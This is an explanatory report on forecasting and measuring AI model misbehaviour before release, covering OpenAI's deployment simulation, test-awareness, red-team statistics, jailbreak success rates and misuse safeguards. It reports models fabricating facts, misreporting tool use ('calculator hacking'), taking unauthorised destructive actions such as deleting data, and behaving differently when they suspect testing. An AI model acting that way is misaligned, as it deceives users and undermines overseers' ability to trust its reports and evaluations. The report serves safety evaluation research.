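The method, which the team calls deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another model, working from fixed instructions, label each reply for every tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
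5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation. In early trials, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, extremism, and help with violent or non-violent wrongdoing, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing search results. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the real rates, and made those for the earlier models retrospectively.

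They compared simulation with two simpler methods. The first was OpenAI's regular safety test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations chosen because earlier models had misbehaved in them. It covers nine of the 11 content categories. The second was to assume that each rate would not change from the previous model.

### Predicting whether a rate would rise or fall

Nine categories and three updates (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, and 5.2 to 5.4) give 27 comparisons between simulation and the test prompts. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the test prompts did so in seven (54%), about as many as guessing would.

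Both percentages are rough because they are based on only 13 cases. The error bars show one standard error, about 7 percentage points for simulation and 14 for the test prompts. They may be too narrow because the same categories recur from one update to the next.

Three of the test prompts' six misses were also ties. No model gave an unsafe reply in the extremism test, so the score could not predict a change in either direction, and Williams and colleagues counted each tie as a miss. That is reasonable, since a test that always gives the same result gives no warning. But without the three extremism cases, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the test prompts in seven of ten, which is a much less striking difference.

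Simulation's advantage also disappeared for smaller changes. In the 14 comparisons where the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, simulation was right eight times and the test prompts nine times. A developer cares most about large changes, but can't know before release which categories will change that much.

These five comparisons show how the methods could disagree. Simulated and real rates are violations per 100,000 replies.

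| Category and update | Unsafe replies to test prompts | Simulated rate | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, 5.2 to 5.4 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing, 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.7% → 0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing, 5 to 5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| Hate, 5.2 to 5.4 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Sexual content, 5.1 to 5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 | 53.0 → 88.7 |

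GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on non-violent wrongdoing, up from 92.3% for GPT-5.2, but the real rate of unsafe replies in that category fell by only about a seventh. It also had a perfect score on extremism, but the real rate there rose more than fivefold. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of both changes. In the last row, both methods predicted a fall, but the rate rose by two-thirds.

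Extremism and the two kinds of wrongdoing are the categories closest to misuse. Across the three updates, simulation predicted the right direction for these categories in eight of nine cases, and the test prompts did so in two, counting the three ties as misses. Nine cases picked after the fact are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that the test prompts do better on misuse than on other content.

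### Predicting the rate itself

Simulation looks less impressive when it has to predict how common a misbehaviour will be. The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results per 100,000 replies. (The GPT-5.2 rates include a small statistical adjustment, so some differ slightly from those above.)

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Simulation's forecast | Test prompts' forecast | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
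| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | none | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | none | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |

The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the simulated rate. The simulation predicted a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the real rate more than tripled.

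Across 60 forecasts for three models, the simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the forecasts are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulated rates and about 0.87 with the GPT-5.2 rates. The typical error is about 1.5-fold for both.

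To compare the methods formally, Williams and colleagues measured how surprising the real counts would be to someone who believed each forecast. If K of N real replies break a rule and the forecast rate is p, then:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower loss means a better forecast. The researchers averaged the differences in loss over all the categories, then calculated the probability that chance alone would give simulation an advantage at least this large. This is the p-value, and researchers conventionally look for one below 0.05.

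The team publicly registered its forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release but before looking at the real rates, it improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. It later found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and correcting them made simulation look worse by comparison.

| Version of the analysis | p-value against previous rates | p-value against test prompts |
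|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections made after seeing the results | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Simulation had a lower loss than assuming the previous rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the final analysis does not support the claim that simulation predicts better. A few common kinds of misbehaviour dominate the average. If fabricated facts had been left out, simulation would have had the lower average loss.

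The advantage over the test prompts is narrow, and Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 should not count as confirmation because they made the last corrections after seeing the results. The only forecasts made entirely before release did not meet the usual standard for outperforming either alternative.

Forecasting from the test prompts was also difficult because the team had to convert scores, such as 7.7% unsafe replies, into real rates. They used a line fitted to just three earlier models in each category. When GPT-5.4's unsafe rate for non-violent wrongdoing fell to zero on the test prompts, the line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the real figure. The same test might produce better forecasts if the line were fitted to more past models.

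Simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Its estimate was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Using the previous rate assumes no change, so it works well when little changes, but it cannot be used to predict that a new model will behave worse.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

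A forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the real product, or because people start having different conversations once the new model is out. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own release. These are the same kind of conversations that produced GPT-5.4's real rates, so any difference between the replayed and real rates must come from the setting. If GPT-5.4's rates also differ between replaying its own conversations and replaying GPT-5.2's, the change in conversations must be the cause, since the model and setting are the same in both replays.

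The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. If it had imitated the product perfectly, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replies with different software from what real users get, a problem it has since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict how users will behave.

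Misuse may be harder to predict than ordinary use. Ordinary users probably asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as they had asked GPT-5.2, but an attacker has a reason to change tactics when a new model refuses an old request. Deployment simulation replays what people wrote to the old model, so it can't include jailbreaks invented for the new one.

Rates also changed from week to week while the same model was in use. In the typical category, they varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions. The team concludes that forecasts should probably use the most recent conversations available. The variation also means that a single week's figures after release could make a forecast look better or worse than it was.

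Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots, and letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the responses of an agent's tools, based on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. At first, a second model labelled the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the tool simulator also had a copy of the code, the original session, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to online services.

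### Tests that models recognise

A model may also behave better in a test because it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, according to OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

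This probably doesn't explain the poor results of the Challenging Prompts, which also come from real conversations. The way they were selected is a more likely reason. They test a model on situations that earlier models handled badly, and the new model may go wrong in largely different ones.

The advantage may also be shrinking with newer models. In a later simulation of coding work, OpenAI found signs in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning that it suspected it was being tested in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic.

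### Public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI can run this study in full. OpenAI notes in a companion post that companies usually can't share private conversations, so outside evaluators rarely see the most informative evidence. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to ChatGPT.

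The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write new final replies to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Misbehaviour rates predicted from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private data. The WildChat predictions correctly identified which of two models would have the higher rate of misbehaviour in 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from reliable. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to spot deception. Without that reasoning, the average error for the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

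These are useful results for a dataset two or three years old, and researchers could apply the same method to any company's model. But WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, and the team checked the forecasts only against ChatGPT's traffic, so the method may work less well for other companies' products.

In an older study, *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had typed into Vicuna, a free chatbot, in March and April 2023 to test filters. They judged 7.1% of the messages toxic, including 1.75% that were jailbreak attempts. Until then, most researchers had developed and tested such filters on social media posts.

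| Filter | Toxic messages caught | Share of warnings that were correct | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 11.7% | 84.3% | 10.5% |
| Perspective | 2.7% | 90.9% | 1.2% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 22.4% | 75.9% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 77.3% | 6.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the filters missed most of the toxic messages. HateBERT caught most of them, but about 15 of every 16 messages it flagged were not toxic. Posts on social media tend to be openly abusive, while people often politely ask a chatbot to produce something abusive.

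Lin and colleagues then trained copies of one small language model on different datasets and tested them all on the real messages. The copy trained on real chatbot messages had an F1 score of 72%, compared with 52% for the best copy trained on older datasets. Combining six older datasets gave only 43%, so more data of the wrong kind did not help. These filters are now out of date, and a toxic message is often just someone being rude to a chatbot, but the study is still a clear example of scores on one kind of text failing to carry over to another.

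### What OpenAI's rates leave out

The rates in the OpenAI study come only from ChatGPT conversations with people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding tool Codex, and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Someone planning a crime might well turn off data sharing or use a temporary chat, and anyone automating a scam would probably use the API. The study therefore leaves out much of the traffic most likely to contain serious misuse.

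The study also counts violations as a share of all replies, whereas a blocking rate is the share of harmful requests that a safeguard blocks. GPT-5.4 gave improper help with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies. If 100 of the 100,000 requests had sought such help, the model would have refused about 84% of them, but if only 20 had, it would have refused about 20%. Like the companies' misuse reports, the study doesn't give the number of harmful requests, so nobody can calculate a blocking rate from it.

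A violation does not necessarily mean that anyone was harmed, or even that the reply reached the user. The simulated rates in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) cover only the model, and OpenAI expects lower rates in the actual product because of its other safeguards.

Finally, the same grader labelled the simulated and the real replies. This makes the comparison fair, but if the grader wrongly labels some harmless replies as violations, it will do so in both sets, and the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI found such mistakes in its regular tests, where it traced an apparent drop in GPT-5.5's hate score to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow.

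### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes simulated forecasts when it releases some of its models. Over time, these could form a public record of how accurate such forecasts are, but that record contains little so far.

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment rules. It described the method as experimental and warned of significant biases. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said nobody could fairly check the GPT-5.5 forecasts because OpenAI had changed its simulation too much since then. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future.

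The harassment forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the earlier figure for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement seems to come from the change in measurement. A forecast can be checked only if the developer keeps the old grader and software and runs them again after release.

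OpenAI checked the simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for deception and similar behaviour. This result shows that the simulation had become fairly realistic, but the check doesn't test a forecast about a new model.

The same system card compares one forecast with later behaviour. In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take serious actions that its user had not authorised, such as deleting data. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw "increases of similar magnitude". It published no figures for the real increase, and the actions were the model's own mistakes, not attempts at misuse.

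OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August update to the model, gives a contrary result. In a test where another AI plays a difficult user in long conversations about self-harm, the share of safe replies fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for the updated GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unsafe replies tripled. But when OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm.

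OpenAI says it will investigate the disagreement. The test was built to be hard, so it may have exaggerated the problem. The trial may also have been too small to detect an increase in such a rare event, and OpenAI does not give its size. A developer who trusted only the test would have delayed the release, but relying on the trial alone might have meant missing a danger to a small number of vulnerable people.

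### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Deployment simulation can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and says the method complements red teaming but does not replace it. If a model gave usable help with a biological weapon once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss it.

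In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict harmful replies after release from tests in which none occurred. A language model's replies vary, so a request that it refuses 999 times may succeed on the next attempt. Each request therefore has its own probability of getting a harmful reply, which researchers can estimate even if every reply they see is a refusal. As the number of requests grows, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is unusually likely to get a harmful reply.

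Let pₙ be the probability of success that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a simple rule:

−ln pₙ = C × n^(−k)

C and k are positive numbers estimated from the ten most effective requests in a small test. As an invented example, suppose the best request in 100 succeeds once in a million tries, and the best in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The left side of the formula then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests, the best in 10,000 will succeed about once in 465 tries, and the best in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 requests and saw only refusals could still expect some users to succeed.

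They tested the rule on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a language model to write 100,000 requests for instructions for making each one. When they used 900 requests to forecast how likely the most effective of 90,000 was to succeed, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, including tests of only 100 requests, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

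A factor of ten is a wide margin, though it may be good enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and counted any that contained a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the most effective request would succeed more than half the time.

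None of this involved real users. The same AI model wrote both the small and large sets of requests from the same instructions, so the study shows that a small test can predict a larger test of the same kind. Real attackers learn from each refusal and share what works, which could make success much more likely than the rule predicts. Jones and colleagues suggest building the small test from past conversations with real users. For misuse, a developer could start with requests from accounts it has banned, although these would leave out attackers it never caught.

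## What a test result can prove, by calculation

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful replies in a test. How much this proves depends mainly on the number of prompts and on how rare the harm is. Kaur (2026) uses elementary probability to calculate this relationship in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and concludes that ordinary benchmarks give strong evidence about common harms and almost none about rare ones.

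### The chance of a clean run

A clean run is an evaluation in which the testers see no harmful output. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to a share p of all the prompts that testers might use, and they pick n of these prompts independently. Each prompt gets a harmless reply with probability 1 − p, so:

chance of a clean run = (1 − p)ⁿ

AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model's true rate of harmful responses is 1 in 100, it has only a 0.5% chance of giving none across all 520 prompts. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance is 59% (0.999⁵²⁰).

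The same formula gives an upper bound on the harm rate when a test produces no harmful replies. Setting (1 − p)⁵²⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one harmful reply more than 95% of the time. This 95% upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of prompts.

The error bar that most researchers use doesn't work when a test finds no harmful replies. It is based on the standard error √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed share of harmful replies, so when s is zero it has no width and wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it is also too narrow for small tests in general. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the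 Wilson interval, which most statistical software can compute, or a simple Bayesian one. The exact method behind the 0.57% figure is also valid, but its intervals are slightly wider than necessary.

### How far a clean run should change a belief

A developer usually wants to know which of two descriptions of a model is more likely to be true, for example that its harm rate is p₁ or that it is a lower rate, p₀. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a clean run is under each:

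likelihood ratio = ((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))ⁿ

Multiplying the odds of the riskier description by this ratio gives the new odds. For 520 prompts and harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who first thought the two descriptions equally likely should lower the probability of the riskier one only slightly, from 50% to 44%. For rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

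A single harmful reply can be evidence that a model is safer. If a model's rate of harmful replies is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, one harmful reply in 520 lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 13%, because a model with that rate would usually have produced about five. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result raises the probability of the higher rate to 61%.

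Kaur uses these formulas to calculate how many prompts a clean run needs. The last three rows compare the harm rate at the top of the column with half that rate.

| What the clean run has to achieve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this harm rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
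| Odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds of the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than delaying a safe one, needs the hundredfold reduction. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is enough for every row at a harm rate of 1 in 100 but for no row at 1 in 10,000. Kaur assumed these harm rates rather than measuring them, so the table shows what a test of a given size could establish, not how safe any model is.

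Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper bound for one. A developer needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. Kaur's calculation treats the two models' results as independent, so a developer who runs both models on the same prompts might need fewer.

Skilled red teaming can provide much more evidence per attempt than a benchmark prompt does. Suppose, for illustration, that a team's full campaign breaks 90% of weak safeguards and 10% of strong ones. If one campaign fails, the odds that the safeguard is weak fall by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds that much at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign instead breaks 85% of strong safeguards, one failure lowers the odds by only a third. To measure how often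 a campaign breaks weak safeguards, a laboratory would have to run it against a safeguard that it knows to be weak, and Kaur says that laboratories almost never report such a figure. An expert's hundred successive prompts count as one campaign, not a hundred independent trials, because each prompt builds on the replies before it.

### Near-duplicate prompts, repeated tries and saved progress

The clean-run formula assumes the prompts are independent, but many benchmark prompts are near-copies of one another. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) compared every pair of prompts in AdvBench. More than 45% of the prompts were nearly identical to another prompt at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a same-sized set of school maths problems.

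A model that refuses one request will probably refuse a near-copy, so the second refusal adds little evidence. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective number of prompts = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If AdvBench's prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper bound after a run with no failures would rise from 0.57% to about 1.9%. Kaur warns that using the effective number this way is only an approximation. The correlation for AdvBench is also unknown, because similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results.

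The correlation varies widely on other benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, gave a model tests of 100 maths problems. The standard deviation of scores across tests was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. For coding tasks from the same software project it was only about 0.04, so grouping mattered much less.

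Benchmarks also usually try each prompt only once, while an attacker can ask again. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful reply to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Some of that 74% may be due to grading errors, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce about one false alarm per request.

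Generating 10,000 replies to every prompt is impractical in regular testing, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then corrected mathematically for the alteration. This let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. They also found that rewording a request, without attempting an attack, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

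For tasks with several steps, what a clean run can prove also depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, give the example of an AI agent that has to complete four steps in order. Testers start it at each step ten times, and it always fails. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the testers can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they can conclude this for only ten attempts. A criminal who uses a model to plan a fraud can usually keep the useful answers and retry the rest, so the second figure is probably more realistic for most misuse.

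### Why no number of prompts is enough without a link to real use

All these bounds apply only to the kind of prompts in the test. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English and answers every one in another language. A million English prompts would give a clean run and an upper bound of 3 in a million, but if attackers wrote only in the other language, the model would help them every time. Kaur argues more generally that a clean run places no limit on the harm rate in real use unless something links the test prompts to real ones.

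One possible link is a cap on how much the mix of requests differs. If no request is more than c times as common in real use as in the test, then:

harm rate in real use ≤ c × harm rate in the test

*COFT* (2026), a paper on fairness in language models, uses a bound of this type. It estimates caps of 1.3 and 1.4 for prompts with a different style or topic. Its method's error rate rose from 9% to 12% and 13% on those prompts, within the limits calculated from the caps. A cap of 1.4 would raise AdvBench's upper bound from 0.57% to 0.8%. A cap of 100 would raise it to 57%, which is too high to be useful. There is no cap if the test omits a kind of attack altogether, and nobody outside the AI companies has the data to estimate a cap for misuse.

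Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) point out in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* that reweighting a test to match real traffic corrects only for differences that researchers can observe. *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes an experiment with a system that answers only when it is confident. When more of the requests were outside the system's subject, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75%. Reweighting restored this to 94%, although the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. But reweighting could not help when the right answers changed and the requests looked the same. Misuse often presents this problem, because a security tester and a criminal may type the same request.

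Replaying recent conversations, as OpenAI did in its deployment simulation, provides a more direct link, though not to attackers who change their tactics.

Kaur also compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with language models. Based on the words used, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real messages, where higher means more alike. A second method, which used a neural network to compare meanings, gave 0.19 and 0.055.

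These figures are weak evidence about misuse, because ordinary chats are mostly harmless. Kaur acknowledges that an adversarial benchmark could be far from ordinary chats and still close to real attacks. Testing this would require a large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur could not find one and considers it a higher priority than bigger benchmarks. On another measure, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the ordinary chats, so a result on one may not apply even to the other.

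### When attack success rates can be compared

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful result. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two such rates is meaningful only if both measure the same thing and each measures it accurately.

Their main example of the first condition is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on the model Llama 2. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. But the first method collected 392 replies to each harmful request and chose the most promising one, while the second collected only one. With 392 tries, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The higher success rate may therefore come from the number of tries rather than a better method.

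Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition alone achieves. They put 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller version of Llama 2 set to vary its replies widely. They tried each request 50 times, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study of the same model had a success rate of 88%, although that study used a different judge.

The second condition fails if the prompts aren't harmful. Researchers in the earlier study wrote those 160 requests to break AI companies' rules, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly lead to a violation of OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may look unsafe without having done anything wrong.

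It can also fail because of the judge, even when the judge is equally accurate for both systems. The expected success rate is:

measured rate = (share of real successes flagged × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose attacks actually succeed half the time against both systems. For system A, the judge labels 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures as successes. For system B, it labels 90% and 30% as successes. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, but the measured success rate is 46% for A and 60% for B. A published example suggests that such errors can reverse a ranking. A rule-based judge scored one jailbreak as succeeding 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge scored it at 64% and 36%.

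Chouldechova and colleagues direct these criticisms at comparisons of success rates, not at red teaming that only looks for weaknesses.

### The same arithmetic for incident studies

Studies of real incidents have the same statistical limits, often with smaller samples. The five smart-contract tools caught 11 of 127 attacks, or 8.7%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 5% to 15%. They caught 11 of the 32 attacks within their scope, or 34%, with an interval of 20% to 52%.

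The count of 11 is exact for the attacks in the catalogue. The interval estimates how the tools would do on future attacks, assuming that those attacks come from the same mix and are independent of one another. If one group of thieves used the same trick many times, the effective number of incidents would be smaller, as with near-duplicate prompts. The interval applies only to coverage by count, not by loss.

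Independence matters even more in the test where five AI agents each attempted the same 22 real thefts and all 110 attempts failed. Treating these as 110 independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of 2.7% on the success rate. But a theft that is too hard for one agent is probably too hard for the others, so the five attempts on each theft are close to repeats. It is safer to count each theft as one trial, which gives an upper bound of about 13% (1 − 0.05^(1/22)). The result is therefore consistent with at least one of the agents being able to carry out up to about one in eight similar thefts.

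To test predictive validity, researchers need pairs of numbers: a benchmark score and an incident coverage figure for each of many safeguards. Suppose a study of ten safeguards found a correlation of 0.6 between the two. The standard way to get an interval is to convert the correlation r to another scale:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

On this scale the standard error is about 1 ÷ √(N − 3), where N is the number of safeguards. For r = 0.6 and N = 10, z is 0.69 and the standard error is 0.38, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.05 to 1.43. This converts back to an interval of −0.05 to 0.89 for the correlation, so the benchmark might predict real protection very well or not at all.

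### How many incidents and systems a convincing test needs

The number of incidents determines how precisely researchers can measure each safeguard's coverage. If the true coverage is near 50%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 independent incidents, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 385. Researchers who want a detection rate for each kind of misuse need that many incidents of each kind.

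Comparing two safeguards takes fewer incidents if both are tested on the same ones. Suppose one has coverage of 60% and the other 50%. With separate sets, researchers would need about 390 incidents for each safeguard to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With a shared set, they would need about 155 in total if 15% of the incidents are caught only by the better safeguard and 5% only by the other.

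The number of safeguards determines how precisely researchers can measure the correlation. The table shows the 95% interval around an observed correlation of 0.6.

| Safeguards tested | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 33 | 0.32 to 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| 250 | 0.51 to 0.67 |

In *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013) used simulations to find how large a sample must be before a correlation stops changing much. They recommended about 250 in typical cases. According to *corEvol*, the corrected version of their code, the original left out the conversion to the z scale, so 250 is best treated as a rough guide.

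Finding 250 different safeguards would be hard. The benchmark BELLS-O, one of the larger comparisons of filters so far, covered 33 systems from 17 developers. Filters from the same developer may share training data and weaknesses, so these 33 systems could provide less evidence than 33 independent ones would.

Too few incidents can also hide a real correlation by adding noise to the coverage figures. Suppose true coverage differs between safeguards with a standard deviation of 10 points, and its true correlation with benchmark scores is 0.6. With 25 incidents per safeguard and coverage near 50%, the measurement error is also about 10 points, and the expected correlation drops to about 0.42. With 100 incidents it is about 0.54. The drop is smaller if every safeguard is measured on the same incidents, because part of the error is shared.

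A reasonable minimum for a first test is therefore about 100 independent misuse incidents and 30 safeguards. That would probably be enough to tell a useful benchmark from a worthless one, but not a good one from a mediocre one. A convincing test would need closer to 400 incidents and 100 safeguards. Anthropic has banned 832 accounts for hacking, so a large company may already have enough cases of one kind of misuse. Outsiders would need the original requests to run the test.

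## How to score misuse safeguards against past incidents

The smart-contract study depended on public code, attacks that could be replayed exactly, a discrete flaw behind each theft, known losses and a fairly complete record of thefts. AI misuse meets some of these conditions only partly and the others not at all, so a study of misuse safeguards would need a different design.

| Condition | Smart-contract thefts | AI misuse |
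|---|---|---|
| Public code | Anyone can download the attacked contract | Open-weight models and some filters are public, but commercial safeguards and attackers' requests are not |
| Exact replay | A theft runs the same way every time | Replies vary, and the version that the attacker used may no longer exist |
| Discrete flaw | Each theft used an identifiable flaw | Present if a request broke the developer's rules, absent if only its purpose was harmful |
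| Known losses | The ledger shows what left the contract | Usually unknown, or based on the attacker's own claims |
| Fairly complete record | Every theft is on a public ledger | Only misuse that somebody noticed and published |

When researchers replay a past incident, the model may answer the same request differently each time. They can handle this by sending the request 20 times and reporting how often the safeguard blocks it. Replaying a whole conversation is harder, because an attacker's next message depends on the model's last reply. If today's model refuses the third message of a recorded conversation, the fourth may no longer make sense, and the researchers have to decide what the attacker would have typed instead.

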